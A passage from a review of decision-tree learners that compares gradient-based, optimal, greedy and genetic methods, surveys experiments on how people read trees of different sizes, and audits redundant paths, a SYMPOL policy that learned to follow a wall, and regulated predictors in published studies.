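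Five data sets are too few to prove that the two learners are equally accurate. GradTree could still have a real advantage on mixed data, where predictions more often depend on combinations of features. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with a safe encoding.

### Why DL8.5 and GeneticTree did badly

The experiment is also weak evidence about optimal trees. Marton and colleagues fixed DL8.5's depth at four and allowed leaves with a single case, while the tuned CART and GradTree trees had depth limits between seven and ten. They explain that greater depths were infeasible on many data sets and that, in preliminary runs, test scores were lower with a depth of five and with trees shallower than four. A fixed depth that does best overall can still be wrong for most data sets. Van der Linden and colleagues found that optimal trees depend on size tuning.

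Marton and colleagues also gave DL8.5 a poor set of features. They divided each numeric feature into five equal groups and turned each group into a yes/no feature. DL8.5 could therefore split on whether an applicant belonged to the middle fifth by age, but not on whether the applicant was older than the youngest 40%. Separating those 40% from the rest took two splits and three leaves, while CART can do it with one split. This made the four-level limit much tighter, because a simple threshold could take up two levels.

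GeneticTree's size penalty explains only part of its low scores. Removing the penalty raised its mean F1 on two-class data from 0.671 to 0.713, still well below CART's 0.755. Its search either failed to find good splits or found the leaked ones.

### GradTree and CART at their actual sizes

Even if every score were sound, the experiment would not show which learner produces more accurate trees with a given number of leaves. GradTree's tree was both smaller and more accurate than CART's on six of the 22 two-class data sets, and CART's was both smaller and more accurate on four. On the remaining 12, the more accurate tree was also larger, so size alone might explain the difference in accuracy.

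The thesis also reports a test less favourable to GradTree, in which Marton ran it and CART with default settings on 19 other two-class benchmarks of 500 to 96,320 cases each. CART scored higher on 13, GradTree on five, and they tied on one. CART's mean score was 0.749 and GradTree's was 0.725. This test had less risk of label leakage because Marton used leave-one-out encoding only for features with more than ten categories.

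He attributes the result to the complexity of the data, which have up to 1,776 features. That cannot be the whole reason, since CART also won on two data sets with only five features. On one of these, a data set of speech sounds, CART won clearly, by 0.834 to 0.792.

In the same test, XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, averaged 0.788 with default settings, about four points above CART. This gap is a rough estimate of the performance lost by using a single tree. Marton selected these data to be difficult for simple models, so the gap is probably smaller on easier problems.

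The original claim holds only in a weaker form. Gradient descent can produce ordinary trees, with one feature per split, that are roughly as accurate as CART's on small two-class problems. These trees have not been more accurate in general, and they take far longer to train.

### Genetic search under a common depth limit

Genetic learners have looked better in studies by their own developers. In 2014, Grubinger and colleagues compared evtree with R versions of CART and C4.5 and with a greedy learner that chooses splits by statistical tests. They measured both accuracy and size and reported that evtree did at least as well as the others, and usually better. The comparison favors evtree because it balances accuracy against size throughout its search, while CART does so only when it prunes.

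Liu and colleagues gave every learner the same depth limit when they tested LLEGO, which uses a language model to breed trees. They ran it on seven two-class data sets and five in which the task was to predict a number. Each learner had ten minutes per run, including tuning, and the scores are averages of five runs. Besides CART, C4.5 and two optimal learners, they included GATree, an ordinary genetic learner. The mean balanced accuracies on the seven two-class data sets were:

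| Learner | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| LLEGO | 76.2% | 76.8% |
| CART | 75.1% | 75.1% |
| GATree | 73.4% | 73.3% |
| DL8.5 | 73.2% | 71.6% |
| GOSDT | 73.1% | 74.0% |
| C4.5 | 71.2% | 73.5% |

At depth four, LLEGO had the best score on all seven. Liu and colleagues do not report the number of leaves, so the only information about size is the depth limit, which allows at most eight leaves at depth three and 16 at depth four.

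GATree was less than two points behind CART, whereas GeneticTree was more than eight points behind in the other experiment. Several differences in design could explain this. GATree started from small CART trees instead of random ones, and it was compared with trees of the same depth. Liu and colleagues also encoded categories by ranking them by their share of positive cases. This gives every case in a category the same number, so the encoding cannot separate cases within a category.

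A longer search also helped GATree. With 100 trees and 200 generations instead of 25 of each, it averaged 75.3% at depth four and beat CART on four of the seven data sets. But the longer search took almost 13 minutes per data set, while CART reached practically the same average in about two milliseconds.

### Where LLEGO's lead comes from

Liu and colleagues trained on only a fifth of each data set, which for the heart disease data is 54 of 270 patients. They did so to bring out differences, because they say the methods perform about equally well with enough data. LLEGO's advantage may therefore be limited to small samples.

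With so few cases, it helps to know in advance which features matter. On five of the data sets, Liu and colleagues also ran LLEGO without the task and feature descriptions:

| Learner | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| LLEGO | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| LLEGO without descriptions | 68.1% | 67.9% |
| CART | 68.3% | 67.7% |
| GATree | 65.4% | 65.8% |

Without the descriptions, LLEGO still beat GATree by two to three points but did not beat CART. Its lead over CART therefore came from what the language model had learned in training about the subject or, possibly, about these public data sets.

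Memorisation is less likely to explain LLEGO's results on two private medical data sets. At depth four, LLEGO scored 62.3% on heart failure and 71.0% on prostate cancer, against 61.0% and 69.4% for CART. GATree, which has no medical knowledge, scored 61.9% and 70.6%, so most of LLEGO's small gain over CART did not require a language model.

The optimal learners were again poorly tuned. Liu and colleagues tried ten settings for GOSDT, with leaf penalties from 0.001 to 1. With two classes, a penalty of 0.5 or more makes a single leaf the best tree on any data, so half of that range ruled out every split. For DL8.5, they tuned only the minimum number of cases per leaf. Its average fell by 1.6 points when the depth limit rose from three to four, which suggests it used the extra leaves to fit noise. A user who could choose between the two limits would often have picked three.

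On the regression tasks, LLEGO at depth four had a lower error than CART on three of the five data sets and a higher error on two. The largest difference was for car prices, where LLEGO and GATree both had a squared error more than 60% lower than CART's. Because GATree did this without a language model, the gain must come from searching over whole trees.

The results for cholesterol and wages are less meaningful. The scale of the errors suggests that Liu and colleagues standardised the outcomes, in which case predicting the average for everyone would give an error of about 1. Every learner had an error above 1 on both data sets, so even LLEGO's trees, which had lower errors than the others, were probably less accurate than predicting the average.

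### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies compares all four families using tuned learners and trees of equal size. The GradTree experiment covers all four, but its trees range from four leaves to several hundred, and its optimal learner had fixed settings. The LLEGO experiment uses the same depth limit throughout but includes no gradient-based learner and no leaf counts.

Most of the tools for such a study already exist. CART can produce trees of different sizes with a finer range of pruning penalties, an optimal learner with different limits on the number of splits, and a genetic learner with different size penalties. Researchers could then plot error against tree size for each learner on the same data, with thresholds that all of them can use.

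GradTree is the hardest to include because it has no size penalty. But its finished trees are ordinary hard trees, so CART's pruning method would work on them unchanged. Pruning them would take very little computation and would show how many of their 28 leaves the accuracy depends on.

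## Experiments with people who read trees of different sizes

Benchmarks measure the size of a learner's trees, but not whether people understand smaller trees better. To test this, researchers have asked people to answer questions using trees of different sizes, recorded their speed and accuracy, and asked for their opinions of the trees. These three measures sometimes give different results.

### Why size might matter to a reader

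The usual argument for small trees is that people can hold only seven items, give or take two, in working memory, so a rule with a dozen conditions is too long to take in as a whole. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) applies a similar limit of five to nine conditions, from a 2000 paper by Feldman. It compares CART trees of depth four or less with trees of up to 20 levels. The deeper trees were less accurate, and their paths were far longer than the limit.

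Lipton's strict definition of transparency also leads to a preference for small trees, since nobody can work through hundreds of splits by hand in a reasonable time. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin argues that important decisions call for models people can read, instead of black boxes with explanations attached. She values models with few parts because they let a reader see how the variables work together, not just one at a time, but she says this kind of simplicity is useful in some fields and not in others.

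A reader's limited memory matters less when the tree is on a page or screen, because someone following one case down it needs only the current question and can forget the ones already answered. Memory matters more when the reader compares distant branches, summarizes the whole tree or has to use it without looking at it. A larger tree could therefore make some tasks harder without affecting others.

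Alex Freitas raised the opposite concern in 2014, that experts may distrust a tree that looks too simple. A doctor who knows that a disease depends on a dozen findings has some reason to doubt a tree with two splits, even if it scores well on test data.

### Four tasks with trees about animals

The most detailed experiment on tree size is in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016). It used a data set of 101 animals in seven classes, such as mammals and reptiles, with 16 features, such as number of legs and whether the animal gives milk. The 11 trees had three to 11 leaves and depths of two to seven, and some had splits with three or four branches.

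Sixty-nine people did the first task, and 52 of them completed the whole survey: 26 students, 19 data-mining experts and seven other IT specialists. Everybody got the same questions, so the researchers could compare each person's performance on one tree with the same person's performance on another. They varied the order of the questions to spread out the effect of practice. The four tasks with right and wrong answers gave these results:

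| Task | What people had to do | Questions | Average time | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find the class of an animal | 30 | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Explain | Say which features would have to change, stay the same or not matter for the animal to get another class | 18 | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement, such as "amphibians have a backbone and do not breathe" | 23 | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
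| Discover | Find the unusual property of a few members of a class, such as birds that cannot fly | 8 | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

People followed trees well but were much worse at learning something new from them. Experience made little difference on the validation task but a large difference on the harder tasks. Experts answered 96% of the "explain" questions correctly, and students answered 83%. On the "discover" questions, the scores were 89% and 64%. All the students had taken at least an introductory data mining course, so people without training might have done even worse.

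### How far down the answer lies

The *question depth*, which is the depth of the deepest leaf a person has to reach to answer, mattered most. Piltaver and colleagues tested its effect on classification in 18 comparisons that kept the number of leaves and branches the same. Greater question depth significantly increased the time people took in 13 of them and how difficult people found the question in 16.

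More leaves also slowed people down, but only on non-trivial questions. If the answer is just below the root, the reader doesn't have to look at the rest of the tree, however large it is. In the "validate" and "discover" tasks, where people had to look through more of the tree, the number of leaves came closer to mattering as much as question depth.

Neither measure had a clear effect on errors. In every task except classification, people made more errors as question depth increased, but the differences were not statistically significant. In the classification task, only about 50 of the 2,070 answers were wrong, fewer than two per question, so the experiment was very unlikely to detect a difference between small and large trees.

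Two features of the design affect how far these results apply. In the "explain" task, deeper questions required more mouse clicks, which accounts for some of the extra time. The researchers chose animals because everyone knows about them, so some people may have recognised a mammal without following the tree, which would hide part of the effect of size. A loan officer reading an unfamiliar credit model would not have that help.

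People took longer and made more errors when a question required them to check a negative statement instead of a positive one. This difference in wording had a larger effect than question depth, the number of leaves or the number of branches.

### What people say makes a tree easy

The survey then asked for opinions. People compared pairs of trees on a scale on which 3 meant that one was much more comprehensible than the other and 0 meant that they were equal. The average preferences were:

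| Preferred version | Alternative | Average preference |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram | Plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves | 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names for features and classes | Meaningless names | 1.54 |
| Diagram with colours and pie charts | Simpler diagram | 1.1 |
| Shallow branches on the left, deep ones on the right | Random order | 0.56 |

More than 90% of participants found the tree with four leaves easier than the one with ten. The layout of the branches mattered less. About 42% preferred the ordered layout, fewer than 10% preferred the random one, and the rest saw no difference. The researchers tested layout only by asking for preferences, so nobody knows whether a better layout also makes people faster or more accurate.

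Depth alone made almost no difference to people's preferences. When two trees had nine leaves each but depths of two and four, the average preference was 0.15. This is consistent with the finding about question depth, because a question may not involve the tree's longest path.

People also rated each of the 11 trees separately. The average ratings correlated at 0.97 with the number of leaves, but only 0.57 with depth. The number of leaves is therefore a good guide to how difficult a tree looks as a whole, while question depth is a better guide to how long a given question will take. Even the largest trees did not get an average rating of "difficult", so the ratings do not show at what size a tree becomes too hard to read.

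Piltaver and colleagues propose a measure that takes both into account. For each leaf, they add up the number of branches at every split on the path to it, then add these totals together. The loan tree has leaves at depths of one, two, three and three, and two branches per split, so its score is 2 + 4 + 6 + 6 = 18. On the 11 animal trees, this measure correlated at 0.90 with the ratings.

Weighting each leaf by the share of cases that reach it raised the correlation to 0.94. If 40% of loan applicants stop at the first question, 30% at the second and 30% at the third, the weighted score is 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.8. For trees with two branches per split, this score is always twice the expected number of decisions, the measure that *Falling Trees* uses. The readers' results therefore give that measure some support, but 11 trees are too few to show whether it is better or worse than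 counting leaves.

The best measure of simplicity may also depend on the data. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which Lage and colleagues used people's responses to choose among trees during training. This process favoured different measures on different data sets, such as the number of nodes on some and the average path length on others.

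### Working through a tree by hand

Slack and colleagues tested Lipton's idea directly by asking 1,000 people, recruited online, to do a model's work. Each person saw a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. For each model, they had to find the output for a given case and then for a slightly changed version of it. The features had letters for names, so nobody could use prior knowledge. The researchers counted only the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried their best. The shares of correct answers were:

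| Model | Original case | Changed case | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Trees were clearly the easiest to work through, but 77% is much lower than the 97.6% for classification in the animal experiment. If everyone who could not follow the tree guessed, only about 54% worked out the answer for the original case. The participants here had less training, the features had no meaning, and the trees had no depth limit. Three of the four data sets were also rotated, which tends to produce slanted boundaries between the classes and therefore larger trees.

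To compare the models, Slack and colleagues counted the operations a computer performs to reach each answer. Each split in a tree takes three operations: reading a feature, checking whether the node is a leaf, and choosing a branch. Two more operations come at the end, so in their example a path with five splits takes 17 operations and a path with ten takes 32. For trees, the number of operations therefore depends only on the length of the path.

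As the number of operations rose, people took longer on both the original and the changed cases. With trees, they also made more errors, a trend that Slack and colleagues read from graphs of the average accuracy for each case. The other two models showed no clear trend in accuracy. The result for trees agrees with the animal experiment's finding that path length matters, and it also suggests that long paths cause errors as well as delays. It does not show that the number of leaves matters separately, because long paths usually occur in large trees.

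The tree's advantage over the other models depends partly on how the researchers displayed them. People compared numbers along a path in the tree, but had to multiply, add and fill in the results for the other two models, and some took more than 30 minutes with the neural network. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also compared types of model. In its small user study, people answered five prompts faster with a tree or a list of rules than with a neural network, and rated both more highly. The trees came from gradient descent, so a gradient-based learner can produce a tree that people find usable. But the study did not compare trees of different sizes.

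### Larger trees and more familiar questions

The trees in the animal experiment had at most 11 leaves, but many learned trees are larger. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2019), in *TREPAN Reloaded*, tested trees with up to 30 splits, or 31 leaves if each split has two branches. Their trees imitated neural networks that predicted either heart disease or the approval of a loan. Each of the 63 participants saw six trees for one of these two tasks: two with up to ten splits, two with 11 to 20, and two with 21 to 30.

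People either classified a case or judged whether a statement about the tree was true, for example that a man's level of education affects his eligibility for a loan. With more complex trees, they made significantly more errors, took longer and rated the trees as harder to understand. This is the best evidence that size affects how often people answer correctly as well as how fast they answer.

Confalonieri and colleagues measured complexity with a score that combines the number of leaves with the number of branches on the paths to them, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two or show how many errors each extra leaf causes. They also recruited friends and acquaintances, 28 of whom had a doctorate, and other readers might find large trees harder.

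Their main aim was to test whether trees become easier to understand when they ask about more general concepts. They used an *ontology*, a formal description of a field that records which concepts are special cases of others. Their learner reduces the gain of a split if its feature is a very specific concept. In their loan example, "loan applicant" gets a specificity of 0.73, so a split on it would keep only 27% of its gain. The resulting trees did better on every measure:

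| Task | Measure | Ordinary trees | Trees with general concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | Correct answers | 87% | 94% |
| Classify a case | Average time | 43 s | 24 s |
| Judge a statement | Correct answers | 78% | 90% |
| Judge a statement | Average time | 36 s | 27 s |

On average, the new trees were only 3% less complex for heart disease and 9% less complex for loans, and the statistical analysis accounted for complexity. The features a tree tests can therefore matter a great deal even if its size barely changes.

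The trees agreed with the neural networks almost as often as before, but their accuracy on test data fell from 82.4% to 80.9% for heart disease and from 86.0% to 82.8% for loans. Confalonieri and colleagues call the loss of accuracy small, but the losses are about as large as, or larger than, the gain from replacing CART with an optimal learner at the same depth. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often people have to read the tree.

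### The same rules in other forms

Any tree can be written as a list of rules or as a table. Huysmans and colleagues compared the three forms in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students who had never used any of them. The students classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent, while the researchers recorded their speed, accuracy and confidence. The students did best with decision tables in which exactly one entry applies to each case.

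Allahyari and Lavesson, also in 2011, asked 50 students to compare pairs of models from three tree learners and three rule learners. The students found trees more understandable than rules. They also tended to find more complex models less understandable, at least on one of the two data sets. The researchers collected only opinions, so their results do not show that students would answer questions about trees more accurately than questions about rules.

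Experiments on rules also suggest that complexity affects speed more reliably than errors. Slack and colleagues cite six studies by Lage and colleagues, with 900 people in total, in which more complicated sets of rules took longer to use but complexity had no significant connection with accuracy. One possible reason is the choice of participants. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), which reports six similar experiments with 600 people, kept only those who could already do the task reasonably well. This excluded the people most likely to struggle with complicated rules and may have raised overall accuracy.

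### When people trusted deeper trees more

An experiment at Cardiff University, reported in *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI* (Zhang, Hall and colleagues, 2022), gives some support to Freitas's concern about overly simple trees. The researchers told 57 psychology students that an AI system could predict the region a wine came from almost perfectly. The students had to learn to do the same from seven measurements, such as alcohol and colour. One group had no help. The other three had *surrogate trees*, which approximate the decisions of another model, of depth one, two and three respectively.

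All the students first classified 60 wines and learned after each whether they were right. They then classified another 60 without this feedback. The groups with trees did much better than the group without, but the depth of the tree made almost no difference to their accuracy. However, students with the deepest tree took about three times as long to decide as those whose tree had a single split.

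Students with deeper trees nevertheless said they understood the AI system better and trusted it more. Those with a tree of depth one or two generally trusted the system less than students who saw no tree.

The score for understanding was an average of seven ratings, including how accurate, complete and detailed the tree's explanation of the AI system was, so this result does not mean that deeper trees are easier to read. A single split is a less complete explanation of a system that uses seven measurements, and it will sometimes contradict the correct answer. A tree that makes the decisions itself is already a complete explanation of the model.

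The trees were also very small, with at most eight leaves, which is within the range that people in the animal experiment found manageable. Zhang and colleagues expect the benefits to stop at some depth, as fatigue and opportunities for error increase. They also suggest that some students may have trusted the deep tree because they had worked so hard to use it. Such trust is useful only if the system is trustworthy, and the students had been told that it was.

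In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people different explanations of a decision tree or a logistic regression and asked whether certain statements followed from the explanation. People understood charts of feature importance and of the model's decision boundaries better than a view of the model's structure. But they were also more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from the charts, and those who did so were overconfident.

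Xuan and colleagues compared types of explanation, not tree sizes. But removing leaves from a tree could cause a similar mistake, because readers may assume that features missing from the smaller tree are irrelevant.

### Using a tree from memory

In an emergency department or on a site visit, people may have to use a tree without looking at it, and working memory should then matter most. In *Comparing Human Use of Fast & Frugal Tree with Machine-Learning Tree*, Chng had people learn a tree for evaluating cars and then apply it from memory. One group learned a tree built by C4.5, and the other learned a *fast-and-frugal tree*, which is a chain like the loan tree.

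In preliminary results, the fast-and-frugal tree seemed easier to use than the C4.5 tree, even when both used the same number of features. People who succeeded with the C4.5 tree had mentally simplified it into something like a fast-and-frugal tree. This suggests that shape matters as well as size. A fast-and-frugal tree is deep for its number of leaves, but it is a single sequence of questions, so there are no separate branches to remember. The published abstract gives no scores, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

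Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, used decision trees to train people to recognise patients who need further tests for suspected cancer. They studied how many rules to teach, since too few leave out useful knowledge and too many overload the learner. They found that certain characteristics of a tree were related to how well people understood it, and they trained a model to predict this understanding.

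They then used the model to choose trees for a different problem, Crohn's disease. People understood these trees significantly better and classified cases more accurately. The experiment is unusual because it measured how well people performed a medical task after learning from a tree. It also suggests that, instead of setting a fixed size limit, researchers could use experiments to learn which trees a particular group of readers will understand.

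### Whether readers would notice the difference between learners

The four experiments that varied the size or path length of trees covered different ranges and found different effects:

| Experiment | Sizes | Speed | Correct answers | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piltaver and colleagues | 3 to 11 leaves | Slower when the answer is deeper | No significant change | Larger trees harder |
| Slack and colleagues | No depth limit | Slower with more operations | Fewer on longer paths | Not measured |
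| Confalonieri and colleagues | Up to 30 splits | Slower | Fewer | More complex trees harder |
| Zhang and colleagues | Depth 1 to 3 | Slower | Almost no change | Deeper trees better |

The most consistent result is that people take longer to read trees as the trees grow. Errors increased only in the two experiments with larger trees or longer paths. Below about a dozen leaves, a larger tree therefore seems mainly to slow readers down, at least those with some training.

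On artificial data, CART needed 11 leaves where an optimal tree had eight. Both sizes are within the range of the animal experiment, but the difference is half that between four and ten leaves, which people clearly noticed. Murthy and Salzberg found that greedy trees had more leaves than the true tree but did not make a typical case pass through more splits. Someone checking a single prediction would therefore hardly notice the extra leaves, though reading the whole tree would mean reading three more rules.

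The difference between GradTree's average of 28 leaves and CART's 34 is harder to judge because no experiment compared these sizes. The size groups in the heart disease and loan experiment each spanned about ten splits, which is too wide to show whether six leaves make a difference. The gap between GeneticTree's four leaves and GradTree's 28 is much larger and falls within the range of that experiment, so readers would probably notice it.

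Developers of new learners often assume that making a tree smaller makes it easier to read, whatever its original size. *Literati*, for example, treats the number of leaves and the depth of paths as the main influences on interpretability. On the Avila data, its trees with more elaborate splits needed 25 leaves to match the training accuracy of an ordinary tree with 35. It is uncertain whether the 25-leaf tree is easier to read, because its splits are harder and the 35-leaf tree is larger than those tested with readers.

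The experiments provide no direct evidence about the largest differences in size, such as eight leaves against more than 100 on the Electricity data, because nobody tested such large trees with a known number of leaves. People probably cannot summarise 100 rules as well as eight, but they might still check individual predictions almost as quickly if most cases reach a leaf after a few questions.

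These experiments leave Rudin's main concern largely untested. They measured how well people could answer questions about a tree or repeat its classifications. None tested whether a doctor or loan officer with a smaller tree is more likely to notice that the tree is wrong.

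## Case studies and audits of finished trees

A tree can score well on test data and be easy to follow, yet still have a fault that can be found only by examining its splits. For example, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, point to two published trees with paths that no case can follow, because the conditions on them contradict each other. Accuracy tests cannot detect these paths because they never cause an error. One of the two trees appears in the paper that introduced OSDT, an optimal learner.

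### Conditions that a prediction does not need

In the loan tree, the path that refuses the 24-year-old applicant has three conditions: no existing loan, a balance of at least 10,354.5, and an age below 26.5. But the tree refuses everyone of that age, so the first two conditions are irrelevant. An applicant who read the whole path might wrongly think that the balance had counted against them.

A *minimal sufficient reason* is a set of conditions from the path that guarantees the prediction but would not if any one condition were removed. For this applicant, it is the age condition alone. Izza and colleagues call a path redundant if it tests features that are not needed for such a reason.

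To find a reason, they compare the path with every leaf that makes a different prediction and list the features that keep the case away from that leaf. The reason has to include at least one feature from each list. The loan tree gives these results:

| Path | Prediction | Features that rule out the other prediction | Minimal sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a loan | Refuse | Loan | Has a loan |
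| No loan, low balance | Refuse | Balance | Low balance |
| No loan, high balance, 26 or younger | Refuse | Age | 26 or younger |
| No loan, high balance, 27 or older | Approve | Loan for one leaf, balance for another, age for the third | All three conditions |

Two of the tree's four paths are redundant, but pruning cannot fix this because removing any of the three splits would change some decisions.

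A better learner cannot always avoid these unnecessary conditions either. Izza and colleagues prove that if the answer is "yes" exactly when at least one of m yes/no features is "yes", every correct tree has a path with m conditions where one would be enough. The loan tree is an example with m = 3, since a loan, a low balance or a young age is enough for refusal. With ten grounds for refusal, the longest path to a refusal would have ten conditions, nine of them unnecessary.

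Even very small trees have redundant paths. In a tree with two classes and three leaves that splits on two different features, the leaf directly below the root has the same class as one of the two lower leaves. The path to that lower leaf does not need the root's condition, because the prediction would be the same on the other side of the root. Limiting a tree's depth therefore limits how many unnecessary conditions a path can have but does not prevent them.

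### How many paths are redundant

*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) reports how many paths were redundant in trees that two learners built from dozens of public data sets. On average, 32.1% of paths were redundant in trees from Interpretable AI's optimal-tree software, run with a maximum depth of six, compared with 46.9% in trees from ITI, a greedy learner run with pruning. The paper describes both learners as heuristic, so the Interpretable AI trees may not be strictly optimal.

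The shares varied widely between data sets:

| Data set | Interpretable AI: leaves | Redundant paths | ITI: leaves | Redundant paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 42 | 33% | 255 | 75% |
| Bank | 57 | 5% | 734 | 69% |
| Heart-c | 22 | 36% | 8 | 87% |
| Mushroom | 20 | 80% | 12 | 50% |
| Pendigits | 61 | 0% | 469 | 25% |

The difference between the two averages probably has more to do with tree size than with greedy splitting. Of the 30 data sets for which Izza and colleagues list detailed results, the ITI tree had more leaves on 20, and on 15 of those it also had the higher share of redundant paths. On the other ten, where the ITI tree had fewer leaves, each learner's tree had the higher share five times.

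Learners that search for a proven optimum also produce trees with redundant paths. Izza and colleagues checked six such trees published by other researchers and found that between 28% and 75% of the paths in each were redundant. One of them, an eight-leaf OSDT tree, classifies finished games of tic-tac-toe. One of its paths checks the centre and all four corners, but an X in both right-hand corners is enough to guarantee the path's prediction. Six trees are too few to show whether optimal learners produce less redundancy than greedy ones for trees of the same size.

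On average, about a quarter of the features in a redundant path were unnecessary with either learner, or one condition in a path of four. Very deep trees had much more redundancy. In an ITI tree of depth 48 for thyroid disease, a path of length 40 had minimal sufficient reasons of only five or six features. Part of that reduction may come from counting a feature once even if the path tests it several times.

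These percentages count each path once, whether it applies to one applicant or to thousands, so they do not measure how many people would get an unnecessarily long explanation. Izza and colleagues also estimate that redundant paths cover 20.1% of the possible combinations of feature values in the Interpretable AI trees and 37.7% in the ITI trees, but many of those combinations may never occur.

They conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if that means giving short explanations. This is too harsh for trees of a readable size. The full path is still a correct reason for the prediction, and a program can quickly remove its redundancy, taking an average of 0.06 seconds for a whole Interpretable AI tree. Finding the shortest possible reason is NP-hard, but a reason with nothing left to remove is usually good enough. Nobody in these studies gave readers the shortened reasons, so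 it is unknown whether readers would make fewer mistakes with them.

A shortened path still depends on the order of the questions, so an applicant who fails all three loan tests learns only about the first. A program can find the other two reasons by considering features that are not on the path, but such a reason may not match any path in the tree.

### A tree that had learned the wrong goal

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduced SYMPOL, which extends GradTree to reinforcement learning. SYMPOL produces a *policy*, a rule that chooses the next action in each situation, and is an alternative to trees that copy a neural network. Copying errors can do lasting damage, because each wrong action also changes the situations that follow. SYMPOL uses a neural network during training to estimate how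 good the tree's actions are, but the finished policy doesn't use the network.

Marton compared SYMPOL with copied trees on five control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The table gives the average score over 25 test runs, where higher is better, and the average number of nodes:

| Task | SYMPOL | Copied tree, depth 5 | Copied tree, depth 8 | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (39 nodes) | 446 (62) | 476 (315) | 500 |
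| Acrobot | −80 (79) | −97 (57) | −75 (173) | −72 |
| LunarLander | −57 (55) | −197 (60) | −150 (270) | 241 |
| MountainCar | 94 (23) | 97 (61) | 96 (312) | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 (56) | −1,251 (62) | −854 (388) | −191 |

SYMPOL's trees averaged 50.5 nodes, or about 26 leaves. The copied trees averaged 60.3 nodes at depth five and 291.6 at depth eight. The depth-eight copies had almost six times as many nodes as SYMPOL's trees but still did much worse on Pendulum and LunarLander. Marton also trained soft trees and converted them to hard ones afterwards. These averaged 16.5 nodes but scored worst on every task.

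SYMPOL did not always match the neural network. On LunarLander, where the task is to land a spacecraft, the network scored about 300 points more, so a user who needed a readable policy would have to accept much worse performance.

In MountainCar, a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. SYMPOL's tree mostly accelerates the car in the direction it is already moving and adjusts the force to the car's position. A reader can see from this rule why the policy works.

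Another tree worked for the wrong reason. In a small grid world called DistShift, an agent must reach a goal square while avoiding lava. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. SYMPOL solved the task consistently, with an average score of 0.939 compared with 0.951 for the neural network, so the problem was not visible in the scores.

The tree was small enough for Marton to print in a single figure, and two rules described its behaviour. The agent kept an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall, and it did not step into lava. It had not learned to look for the goal or find a way around the lava, but following the wall happened to lead to the corner where the goal was.

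Marton then moved the goal and the lava to random positions, and the agent got stuck, as one could expect from reading the tree. Policies that people cannot read failed in the same way. After he retrained SYMPOL with random positions, the agent avoided lava and walls and walked to the goal.

Testing alone would have revealed this fault as soon as somebody moved the goal, whether the policy was a tree or a neural network, but more runs in the original grid would not have. Marton learned which test to run by reading the tree, before the agent had failed at anything. This is useful when there are too many possible changes to test them all.

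The case is weak evidence that small trees generally help people find faults. The designers of DistShift built it to expose this type of mistake, so Marton had reason to look for one. He also knew the method well, and the splits tested things that are easy to picture, such as whether a certain square contains lava. No other readers tried to find the fault, and no comparison group was given a larger tree or a neural network. We can't estimate from one success how often readers would miss such a fault, or how large a tree would have to be before they did.

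Marton argues that a copied tree would be less trustworthy here because it may differ from the policy it imitates. That difference matters if somebody reads the tree while the neural network makes the decisions. If the copy makes the decisions, reading it is just as informative as reading a SYMPOL tree. In DistShift, the copied trees scored slightly higher, at 0.952 and 0.954.

### What published studies reveal about their data

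Readers can also check which information a tree uses, which matters when a law restricts the use of health records, financial details or data about children. In *Governance by Evidence*, Veskoukis and Kalles (2025) examined how often published decision-tree studies use such data. They worked from the studies' abstracts rather than the trees themselves, using a language model to extract the *predictors* (the features given to the learner) and match them with passages from 13 European and American legal frameworks.

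Of the 19,405 initial records, 8,386 were about decision trees. Of these, 4,686 belonged to the industry the search targeted, and only 596 named at least one predictor clearly enough to count. These 596 papers named 1,749 predictors. The largest specific categories were health (278), behaviour (210), environment (184) and data about children (179).

The language model then judged which laws covered each predictor. It found 2,329 links between a predictor and a law with high confidence, but many were wrong. A person checked a sample of 1,000 records without seeing the model's answers. From this check, Veskoukis and Kalles estimated the share of correct results at each of five steps and multiplied them:

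0.941 × 0.923 × 0.760 × 0.800 × 0.786 ≈ 0.415

About 967 correct links remain after the correction. The number of regulated predictors is smaller, because one diagnosis can fall under several laws. The more detailed counts seem to leave out the correction, since four of the healthcare entries alone add up to 1,119. The proportions are more reliable, because the same correction applies to every group. Healthcare accounts for more than half of the regulated predictors over the whole period, although education had the largest share from 2023 to 2025.

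New laws had no clear immediate effect. In the year of a new law, the number of regulated predictors per paper was about 6% higher than the earlier trend implied, with a margin of error from 11% lower to 25% higher. The number then fell by about 4% a year, not significantly faster than before.

The audit shows that trees in research often use sensitive data, at least in some fields. It does not show that this use was illegal, because legality depends on the purpose, the place and any consent. The audit covers publications, and the trees that companies use may differ. Most of the abstracts named no predictor that passed the check, but the full papers may well name some, so that share does not measure how openly researchers report their data.

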